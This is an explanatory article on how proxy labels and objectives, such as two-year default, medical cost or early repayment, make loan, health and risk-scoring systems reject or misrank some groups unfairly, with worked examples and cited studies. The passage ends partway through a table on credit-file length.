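# Optimising the wrong objective in AI decision systems: how proxy targets produce unfair loan rejections and other high-stakes errors

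## From a lender's goal to an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that uses data about a person to make a decision about them, or a recommendation that staff then act on. Banks use these systems to approve or reject loans, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to decide who gets benefits. In lending, the system is usually built around a credit score, which the World Bank's *Credit Scoring Approaches Guidelines* (2019) define as a statistical estimate of the probability that an applicant or borrower will default or fall behind on payments. Lenders first used scores to accept or reject applications and now also use them to set prices and credit limits.

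An AI decision system works towards a measurable substitute for its owner's goal. A lender's goal is, roughly, to lend to people who will repay. Nobody can observe repayment on the day of the application, so the lender chooses a label and an objective that it can measure. The label is a recorded outcome of past loans that the model learns to predict. The objective is a quantity to increase or reduce, such as accuracy, profit or processing time. A label or objective that stands in for an unmeasured goal is a proxy target. If the proxy follows the goal less closely for one group of applicants than for another, a system can perform well on the proxy and still reject people in the first group who would have repaid.

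### Where the idea comes from

The general problem is older than machine learning. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of an article he first published in 1975, collected cases of organisations that reward one behaviour while wanting another. In one case, the health claims division of an American insurance company wanted to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and complaint letters. Policyholders complained when the firm underpaid them but not when it overpaid. The firm also tracked the percentage of claims paid within two days, which would have fallen if employees had written to doctors to clear up ambiguous forms. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with "objective" criteria, simple numerical standards that may work for highly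 predictable jobs but tend to displace the goal elsewhere.

Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed that this was folly. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, they replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system can look inconsistent for good reason. Their argument has some force for a lender, which wants many loans and few losses, but less where nobody chose the mismatch or knew it was there.

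Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, dates from 1975 and holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart was concerned with what happens after people adapt to the measure, but a loan model can go wrong without any such adaptation, because the label it was trained to predict may never have matched the lender's goal.

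The law article *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014; printed 2016) brought the problem into the study of discrimination by computer. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) draws from that article five ways a system can discriminate without anyone intending it. The first is through the definition of the "target variable", the outcome the model is to predict. The others are through the labelling of past examples, the collection of those examples, the selection of inputs, and inputs that act as proxies for a protected characteristic. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months doing fieldwork with a company's data science team and watched it choose target variables. The staff negotiated the choice as they went along and rarely considered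 fairness explicitly.

### One application, stage by stage

Suppose someone applies online to a bank for a £5,000 loan over five years.

A bank decides what counts as a good customer before any application arrives. In Britain, Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024) lists credit risk, the risk of financial loss from granting a loan, as only one of several aspects of creditworthiness that lenders should consider. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises US banks, emphasises loss and gives avoiding as many undue risks as possible as a main task of underwriting. A bank that aims to lend to people who will repay can err by lending to people who won't or by refusing people who would. An instruction to avoid risk, though sensible for a bank supervisor to give, addresses only the first error.

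The next step is choosing the label. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses a bank as its example of problem formulation, the step that turns a practical problem into a prediction task. The bank wants creditworthy borrowers but ends up predicting the probability of a missed payment. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write the outcome that people care about as Y* and the recorded proxy as Y. Every lender's database contains default (Y) in some form, but no database contains creditworthiness (Y*). Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call the gap between the outcome and its proxy a "target-construct mismatch".

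"Default" also needs a definition. In *New Definition of Higher-Risk Consumer Loans and Securities* (2015), the scoring company VantageScore counted a loan as a default if, within two years, the borrower fell 90 or more days behind or entered bankruptcy, or the lender wrote the loan off. FICO scores, the best-known American credit scores, likewise rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency in the 24 months after scoring, according to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007. Under a two-year, 90-day definition, a five-year loan counts as a default if the borrower loses a job, falls 100 days behind in the first year, then catches up and repays everything with interest. It counts as a success if the borrower pays on time for two years and stops in month 25.

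Some borrowers have fallen too far behind to count as good but not far enough to count as bad. Modellers usually drop these "indeterminates" from the training data for application scores, and *The Credit Scoring Problem*, an online chapter on the mathematics of scoring, warns that this biases the estimate. The label can also reflect the bank's opinion of the borrower, because under the Basel rules on bank capital, a loan can be in default if the bank considers the borrower unlikely to pay in full.

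Choosing a label for convenience can take it far from the original goal. The company that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp collects the details of people with poor or short credit histories who want car finance, and sells these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads, and defined a good lead as one that the dealer could finance. Few dealers shared their approval records, so the team turned to credit scores, which the company held for only about a tenth of its leads, and then only as ranges. Market analysis and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500. Each step had a practical reason, but together they replaced the quality of a lead with whether a score produced by another organisation was above a cut-off. Many people had scores between 476 and 525, where the models did little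 better than chance, and the company halted the project. A business analyst explained the failure as a difficulty in telling one low score from another, and no longer mentioned the original question about good leads. One abandoned project can't show how common this is, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the same firm.

To train the model, the bank then needs past loans with known outcomes, so it uses past borrowers as a stand-in for current applicants. The choice of years matters. VantageScore's two windows ran from July 2007 to June 2011, a period that includes the financial crisis. The choice of borrowers also matters, because a lender has repayment records only for applicants whom it or another lender accepted. This gap is known as the selective labels problem.

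The features, or inputs, stand in for the applicant's circumstances. In application scoring, the simplest design the FDIC describes, the lender assigns points for items such as length of employment, time at the current address, renting or owning, and income, and adds them up. More recent models combine far more inputs by less transparent methods, but they still depend on what is on file. For example, some banks did not report customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus. A scoring model might then use the highest balance a customer had ever drawn in place of the limit, so the customer could appear to be using more of their available credit than they were and get a lower score. An applicant with a thin file, a credit record too short or sparse to support a reliable score, may get no standard score at all. Guerdan and colleagues also distinguish a model's inputs from the context that only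 a human decision-maker sees. For example, the model may have a record of last year's missed payments, but a loan officer might learn over the phone that they followed a hospital stay.

The model uses these inputs to produce a score for the applicant, such as an estimated 60% probability of repayment. The FDIC's chapter for examiners warns that scores simplify a complex reality and at best approximate risk.

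A lender turns the estimate into an approval or a rejection by setting a threshold, or cut-off. Banks choose their thresholds according to how much risk they are willing to take. To find the threshold that maximises profit, suppose *p* is the probability of repayment, *g* is the lender's gain on a loan that the borrower repays, and *l* is its loss on a default. Approving the loan is profitable on average when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*, that is, when *p* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). If the bank expects to gain £1,000 on a good loan and lose £4,000 on a bad one, the threshold is 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. The applicant at 60% falls below it, and the bank would expect to lose £1,000 by lending to them. This threshold maximises the bank's expected profit, which is another measurable substitute for the goal.

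A person may still review the application. *Credit Scoring* (2003), a guide for banks, recommends using the score to sort out the very good and very bad applicants so that staff can focus on borderline cases. The FDIC describes a version with two scores, often one from the application and one from a credit bureau. The bank accepts applicants who pass both cut-offs and rejects those who fail both. Those who pass only one fall into a grey area, where management can look for good risks that a single score would have missed. Review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer defers to the score, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that staff tend to follow a computer's advice, partly to limit their own responsibility.

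The prediction, the decision and what happens to the applicant afterwards are separate things. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for distinguishing them because institutions mostly test these systems on how well they predict and have no mechanism to hold them to good results.

### Proxy target, proxy feature and recording error

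Three different faults can hide behind the remark that "the data are biased", and each needs its own repair.

A proxy target is a fault in what the model predicts. The borrower who fell 100 days behind and then repaid in full is correctly recorded as a default, but default within two years is different from failure to repay. Cleaning the database would not fix this, so the lender would have to choose another label.

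A proxy feature is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that reveals race. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, gave US employment regulators the example of Evolv, a company that predicted how soon workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but left it out because residential segregation could tie distance to race. They describe such models as "too good" because the input may really predict the outcome, and the harm comes from accurately reproducing existing inequality. Distance can also cause harm through the target. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage,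 which would remain even if distance were removed from the inputs.

A recording error is a false entry in the label. For example, a borrower pays on time, but a clerk credits the payment to the wrong account, so the file shows a default. Correcting the record fixes the error.

The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Ground(less) Truth* treats the whole gap between creditworthiness and default as measurement error, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* defines label bias as measurement error in the outcome variable, with arrest and actual offending as its example. In the narrower terms used here, arrest is a proxy target for offending, because a police force may record every arrest correctly and still have a poor record of who committed crimes. Label bias here means a gap between label and goal that differs systematically between groups, whatever its cause.

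Label bias is hard to detect. A developer normally tests a model on held-back cases from the same records as the training data. Passi and Barocas point out that if the labels are wrong in the same way in both sets, the accuracy figures measure how well the model predicts the label, not how well it predicts the true outcome. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) also consider label bias harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. Their examples come from health care, where medical cost has been used as a proxy for medical need.

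### False rejections and false approvals

A false approval is a loan to someone who does not repay. The lender bears most of the loss, though the borrower may also be left with debts and a damaged credit record. A false rejection is a loan refused to someone who would have repaid it. The lender loses the profit on one loan, while the applicant goes without the car or house, or borrows elsewhere on worse terms.

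A false approval shows up in the lender's accounts within months, but a false rejection leaves no trace because the applicant never had the chance to repay. Kerr noticed the same imbalance in medicine, where declaring a sick person well has more visible consequences than declaring a well person sick, so doctors tend to make the second error. The threshold formula also omits the applicant's loss, although it includes the lender's forgone profit, *g*. A bank can apply the formula perfectly and still refuse people for whom the loan would have been worth far more than £1,000.

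### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose the bank scores 100 applicants from each of two groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, every applicant scores either 90% or 60%, and the threshold is 80%. These invented figures include the true outcome for every applicant, which no real lender has.

| | Score 90%: approved | Score 60%: rejected | Approval rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
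| Group A | 80 people, 72 would repay | 20 people, 12 would repay | 80% | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| Group B | 40 people, 36 would repay | 60 people, 36 would repay | 40% | 36 of 72 (50%) |

Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. The scores in the table are calibrated, because in both groups nine in ten people who score 90% would repay, as would six in ten who score 60%. Approval rates are equal when the bank approves the same share of each group, but here it approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. False-rejection rates are equal when the bank rejects the same share of the people in each group who would repay, but here it rejects one in seven of them in group A and half in group B.

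The bank could equalise approval rates by accepting 40 more people from group B's lower band. About 24 of them would repay and 16 would not, which would cost the bank an expected £40,000. Group B's false-rejection rate would drop to about 17%, near group A's. But the bank would approve 71% of group B's eventual defaulters, compared with 50% of group A's, and people with the same score would face different decisions depending on their group.

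Changing the numbers would not remove the conflict. When groups differ in how often they repay, calibration, approval rates and error rates generally cannot all be equal between them. For instance, a calibrated score cannot give both groups the same false-rejection rate and the same false-approval rate, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

Any flaw in the label affects all of these comparisons. If "would repay" in the table actually meant "would not fall 90 days behind within two years", the scores would be calibrated to that outcome, and some of the people counted as defaulters would have repaid.

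American discrimination law addresses such gaps through two doctrines, and *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) applies both to automated credit pricing. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If A and B were racial groups, the single 80% threshold would raise a question of disparate impact, and a lower threshold for group B alone would raise a question of disparate treatment.

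## Predicting a stand-in outcome: medical cost for need, early repayment for long-run profit

Label bias remains however well a model predicts the label, and even perfect predictions can rank people in the wrong order. The clearest evidence comes from American health care, where researchers had records of both the label and something close to the goal. The nearest equivalent in lending is a study of human loan examiners in Britain, whose employer paid them based on a short-term result.

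### How a perfect prediction misranks people

Suppose a hospital runs a care programme for the patients with the greatest medical need. Need is the true outcome, Y*, but the hospital has no direct record of it, so it uses next year's medical spending as the label, Y. In group A, each unit of need leads to $2,000 of spending. In group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor, each unit leads to $1,600. The hospital admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least $8,000.

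Even if the hospital's model predicts spending perfectly, a patient in group A reaches the cut-off at a need of 4, while a patient in group B reaches it at a need of 5. Someone in group B with a need of 4.5 will cost $7,200 and miss out, while a healthier person in group A with a need of 4 gets a place.

In symbols, Y = *b* × Y*, where Y is spending (the label), Y* is need (the true outcome) and *b* is the spending per unit of need in a person's group. A cut-off of *c* on spending is then a cut-off of *c* / *b* on need, so a single cut-off is unfair to the group with the smaller *b*, whose members must have greater need to reach it. If *b* were the same in both groups, spending would rank patients correctly. Random errors in the label would make the ranking less reliable but would not favour either group.

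Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a more general definition. Take the best possible prediction of the label, using every input and the person's group. Then compare people from different groups who have the same prediction. If their average true outcomes differ, the label is biased:

E[Y* | prediction = *s*, group A] ≠ E[Y* | prediction = *s*, group B]

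This definition assumes the best possible model, so the bias it describes cannot come from poor modelling. Testing the hospital's model against spending would reveal nothing wrong. To detect the bias, the hospital needs another measure of need that does not have the same fault. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how anyone could detect a biased label without such a measure.

A less accurate prediction of spending can produce a better ranking of patients by need. Suppose the model's inputs include each patient's need, measured from their diagnoses, but not their group. If the groups are equally common at every level of need, the model's best estimate of spending is $1,800 per unit of need. These estimates are wrong for every patient but rank patients exactly by need. Adding group as an input would make the spending predictions exact, but the model would again misrank patients by need.

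### Medical cost as a label for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems try to find the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and other payers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

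The researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and later outcomes for primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

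The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score was a poor measure of health. At its 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions is a crude measure, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients.

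The difference came from spending. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific illnesses. Average costs hide this gap because Black patients in the sample were sicker and cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss other possible causes, including transport, work and child care, patients' distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Their data do not show how much each contributes.

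To estimate the effect on admissions to the programme, they simulated selection without the gap in health. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They continued until patients on either side of the cut-off were equally sick. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These swaps relied on patients' actual health, which would not be available to any model in advance, so the 46.5% figure measures the bias and does not predict what a better algorithm would achieve.

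In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested each model on a third of the data, which they had kept out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

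| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group and reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance similar, though a drop of about a quarter would matter to an insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients. But care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. On avoidable costs, the chronic-conditions model did almost as well as the total-cost model, and it found far more illness.

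Doctors could have corrected the scores, since enrolment depended largely on how they responded to them, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%. The doctors received information from patients' health records and insurance claims along with the referral, so a human reviewer with extra information is not necessarily much of a safeguard.

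### What has happened since

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training method. This cut the excess to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. In 2019 they hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

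The team also released a synthetic copy of the data, which later researchers used to study label bias. Mhasawade and colleagues trained one cost model without race and one with it. Adding race made the spending of Black and White patients equal at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. A hospital that tested only for fairness in cost would have counted this as an improvement.

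Including race as an input can sometimes reduce a disparity. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines a risk model with a faulty input, family history of disease, which records omitted more often for some racial groups than for others. Without race, the model underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The label was sound, so predicting it better also meant predicting the goal better. Whether a model should include race therefore depends partly on whether the fault is in the inputs or the label.

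*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a tool that compares possible labels and finds the least biased one from a small sample. With 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, it could compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions and identify the fairest of the three. The tool can only choose among labels that have already been recorded.

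Recorded chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a disease usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements. Each model selected 10% of people for testing. Among non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, 32% were selected using the recorded label and 89% using the measured one. Among white participants with unrecorded diabetes, the share selected was the same with either label.

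The improvement came almost entirely from testing more non-white people. The model with the measured label selected 74% of non-white participants who had no recorded diagnosis, while the other model selected 26%. With either model, about 3% of the non-white people selected had diabetes, barely above the 2.6% rate among all non-white participants without a diagnosis. Using the new label meant more tests for a group with more undiagnosed diabetes (the rate among white participants was 0.7%), but it did little to identify who in that group had the disease.

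### Early repayment as a label for long-run profit

A lender can make the same mistake by judging a loan too soon. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a British company that made small loans at very high interest rates. People, not software, decided who got a loan, but their target was a measurable proxy, as a model's would be.

The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual interest rate of 663%. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top up the loan to its original amount. The company made most of its profit from these top-ups over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

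Its loan examiners had a different incentive. They earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The company used early defaults because examiners had a 62% turnover rate over six months, so most would have left before anyone could measure the long-run results of their decisions.

Comparing the profit on loans to marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would reject, can show whether examiners were stricter with some groups. If examiners hold every group to the same standard, marginal applicants should be equally profitable in each. If marginal immigrants are more profitable than marginal native-born applicants, immigrants have had to meet a higher standard. Comparing the average profit on all loans to each group would not show this, because one group might contain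 more very profitable customers.

The company's branches made this comparison possible by assigning first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation, so whether someone met a lenient or a strict examiner was close to random. Immigrants went to examiners of the same ethnic background, and the rotation was random within that set. Examiners could only approve or reject, because the company set the amount and the interest rate. An applicant's chance of taking out a loan was 36 percentage points higher with the most lenient examiner than with the strictest. Since lenient and strict examiners saw similar applicants, any difference in the profits from those applicants should come from the extra loans the lenient examiners approved.

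Dobbie and colleagues used this method on 45,507 first-time applications to 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. They calculated long-run profit as everything a borrower paid on the first loan and any later ones, minus everything the company lent them. The marginal native-born applicant brought in a profit of £197, and the marginal immigrant brought in £570 more. The marginal younger applicant brought in £340, and the marginal older applicant £348 more. Profit did not differ significantly between men and women. The examiners were turning away immigrants and older people who would have been more profitable than some of the applicants they accepted.

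When the researchers repeated the test with early default, which affected the examiners' pay, they found no significant bias. Marginal immigrants were only 2.5 percentage points less likely to default on their first loan than marginal native-born applicants. Marginal older applicants were 14.4 points less likely to default than marginal younger ones, but this estimate is so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the examiners were too strict with older people by the short-run measure too.

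Other evidence also supports the bonus as the cause of the bias. The examiners were fairly good at avoiding early defaults and very poor at finding profitable customers. Compared with the most lenient fifth of examiners, the next fifth rejected an extra 8.5% of applicants. Their default rate was 2.3 percentage points lower, but they made £29 less long-run profit per applicant, which was worse than if they had rejected the extra applicants at random.

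Immigrants and older applicants were also more likely to default early than other applicants with the same predicted long-run profit. Dobbie and colleagues suggest that these applicants had less ready cash and so were more likely to miss a payment after an unexpected bill or a drop in income, but they lacked the income and spending data to check this. Prejudice is a less likely explanation, at least for immigrants, because they usually met an examiner from their own background.

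The researchers' model of the examiners' behaviour has the same form as the hospital example. The early result of a loan equals β times its long-run profit, plus some noise, and β is smaller for immigrants and older people. An examiner who applies one standard to early results therefore requires more long-run profit from the groups with the smaller β. This can happen without any prejudice or false belief about the applicants. It could also persist despite competition, since a rival firm that paid its examiners the same way would tend to reject the same people.

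The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict long-run profit and simulated its decisions. These decisions would have earned the company about £163 (61%) more per applicant on marginal decisions and £55 (21%) more per applicant overall. The researchers found no evidence that the model underestimated the profit from immigrants, older people or women. The calculation assumes that the model's predictions were correct for people who never took out a loan, so the real gain could be smaller.

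Long-run profit was closer to the company's aims than early default, but it is not necessarily a good measure of whether people could afford their loans. At an interest rate of 663%, a very profitable customer may be someone who keeps topping up a debt they cannot clear. Dobbie and colleagues do not claim that the rejected applicants would have been better off with a loan, because the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown.

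### The same choice in a loan model

The British lender could have trained a model on early default or on long-run profit, using the same applicants and inputs. A model trained on early default would have copied the examiners' mistake, probably more accurately.

Ordinary bank loans can raise the same problem. Suppose 100 people with steady salaries and 100 people with seasonal incomes each take out a five-year loan. In each group, 88 people eventually repay in full, and the 12 who never do all fall 90 days behind within the first two years. Another 3 salaried borrowers and 13 seasonal workers also fall 90 days behind, but they catch up and repay in full.

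If the bank defines default as falling 90 days behind within two years, it will record 15 defaults among the salaried borrowers and 25 among the seasonal workers. A model with income type as its only input will give salaried applicants an 85% probability of repayment and seasonal workers 75%. With a threshold of 80%, the bank will approve every salaried applicant and reject every seasonal worker, although the two groups eventually repay at the same rate. If immigrants are more likely to have seasonal work, the bank will reject more of them for a reason unrelated to whether they eventually repay.

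The bank could avoid this by following each loan for the full five years, but it would then have to train its model on loans at least five years old, made when the economy and its customers may have been different. With a two-year label, it can use more recent loans.

Unlike a default label, a profit label reflects how much a late payment costs the bank. A borrower who misses three payments and then catches up may cost the bank a little in administration, while one who disappears may cost it thousands of pounds, yet the default label treats them the same. But profit also depends on the interest rate, so a group may appear more valuable simply because the bank has charged it higher rates in the past. A bank can reduce its dependence on any single label by checking whether the same groups do badly on early arrears, final repayment and profit.

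### When an extra input makes the prediction worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a label is biased, adding an input to a model can improve its prediction of the label but worsen its prediction of the true outcome. This contradicts a common assumption among people who build predictive models, that more information can only help because a model gives no weight to useless inputs.

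The main example is arrest as a label for crime. American judges often use risk scores when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The scores are meant to estimate the danger to the public, but the training data contain later arrests and convictions, not crimes. Whether someone gets arrested depends on both what they do and how heavily police patrol the area. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that American policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black people.

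In an invented example, Ana and Ben have each been arrested twice. Police detect half of all offences in Ana's neighbourhood and a quarter in Ben's, so their records suggest about four past offences for Ana and eight for Ben. Suppose people in both neighbourhoods commit six offences on average, and a person's future offending tends to fall halfway between their past level and this average. The best estimate is then five future offences for Ana and seven for Ben. At the same detection rates, however, the expected number of arrests is 2.5 for Ana and 1.75 for Ben, so a model that predicts arrests would wrongly rank Ana as more likely to reoffend.

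If the model uses neighbourhood, it will predict arrests more accurately and rate Ana as the greater risk, although Ben is likely to commit more crimes. If it uses only past arrests, it will give them the same score, which is still wrong but a smaller error than ranking Ana above Ben.

A model that uses only inputs X will generally predict the true outcome better than one that also uses Z if, among people with the same X, higher values of Z go with higher values of the label but lower values of the true outcome. The same is true if both directions are reversed. Ana and Ben's case is an example, where X is the number of past arrests and Z is the level of policing.

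The proof is short. Write Ŷ for the larger model's prediction. Its mean squared error on Y*, minus that of the smaller model, is at least

−2 × E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

The covariance measures whether the larger model's predictions rise or fall with the true outcome among people who have the same X. If it is negative on average, the whole expression is positive, and the larger model has the greater error. The simpler rule about the direction of Z also requires the prediction to be linear in Z. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps, as the usual advice holds.

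Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors found the same effect in the synthetic health data from the cost study. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other using only the 128 inputs that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model would enrol had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model would enrol more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tested. A hospital with no better label than cost could therefore improve its choices by leaving out past spending and demographics.

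Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how a model's inputs can pass on bias in its labels. They considered labels based on human judgements, where evaluators favour one group on average. The resulting model's bias has two parts. The first is the bias it would have had with correct labels, and the second is the size of the evaluators' average favouritism multiplied by how clearly the inputs reveal a person's group.

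They tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each with an admissions score between 4 and 20. They treated these scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of *b* points each. Their model had no gender field, but it used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of documents such as essays and reference letters. The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, and the multiplier was 0.91 out of a possible 1. Removing the gender field therefore gave applicants almost no protection. With *b* set to 1, the biased labels would shift the model's scores by about 1.8 points in favour of the male version of an otherwise identical application.

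Isley and colleagues had more success when they replaced the embeddings with hundreds of specific criteria, such as coursework, grades and work experience. This reduced the gap between men and women and improved measures of the quality of the selected students.

Their experiment also shows that a gap between groups does not prove that the label is biased. Even with the original scores as labels, the embedding model rated female versions of applications about 0.6 points higher than male versions. The embeddings may have missed relevant information that was correlated with gender, leading the model to use gender as a substitute. Missing inputs might also explain why a well-known hiring algorithm at Amazon marked down CVs containing words such as "women's", though people usually blame the company's past hiring decisions.

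It is hard to know which inputs to leave out, because the rule depends on a true outcome that nobody has recorded. Using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel compared a model based on age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. They could not observe undetected crimes, so they simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model was better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the larger model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. Arrest records alone are not enough to tell which assumption is true.

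A bank deciding whether to use postcodes has a similar problem. Postcodes might help predict who will fall 90 days behind within two years, but the bank would need data on final repayment to find out whether they also help predict who will eventually repay.

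## Accuracy as the objective

Even if a bank's label records exactly what it wants to know, such as whether each borrower eventually repays in full, its model can still treat a group badly. A common objective for such models is some form of average accuracy, and a model can do well on average while making far more mistakes about one group than another.

### What the average assumes

To train a model, developers adjust it until its average loss on past cases is as small as possible:

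*L* = (1 / *n*) × Σ ℓ(*ŷᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of past borrowers, *yᵢ* is the outcome for borrower *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction of that outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between them. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, *L* is the error rate and accuracy is 1 − *L*. Most training methods use smoother penalties, such as the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, but average them in the same way.

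The simple penalty adds 1 to the total for every error, whether the bank turns down a good borrower or lends to a bad one. The most accurate rule therefore approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. A bank that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, as in the earlier example, would make many unprofitable loans this way.

The average also gives each group influence in proportion to its size. If group A supplies 90% of past borrowers and group B supplies 10%, then

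*L* = 0.9 × *L*(A) + 0.1 × *L*(B)

If group A is more than eight times as large as group B, a change to the model that lowers A's error rate by one percentage point and raises B's by eight still lowers the average error rate. This can happen without anyone intending to favour group A.

Accuracy is especially uninformative when defaults are rare. If 5% of applicants would default, approving everyone is 95% accurate. A model that rejects three of the five defaulters in every hundred applicants, but also rejects four good borrowers, makes six mistakes and is only 94% accurate. But if the bank loses £4,000 on a default and gains £1,000 on a good loan, as before, the model saves it £12,000 in losses and costs it £4,000 in forgone profit.

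Lenders usually judge their models by measures other than accuracy. One of the most common is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen good borrower a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A model that approves everyone without ranking them also scores 0.5, however rare defaults are. The AUC does not depend on the approval threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models but means it cannot show how many people a lender will reject.

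Expected profit does take account of the threshold. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, write a mortgage lender's expected profit on a loan as

α + β*R* − γδ − *c*

where α is income from fees, β*R* is income from interest at rate *R*, δ is the borrower's probability of default, γ is the lender's loss if that happens, and *c* covers other costs. The lender adds this up over everyone it approves. Each error now counts at its cost to the lender, but a small group still contributes little to the total.

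### When a short file means different things in two groups

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the bank knows only whether each has a long or a short credit file.

| | Long files | Of these, would repay | Short files | Of these, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 760 (95%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
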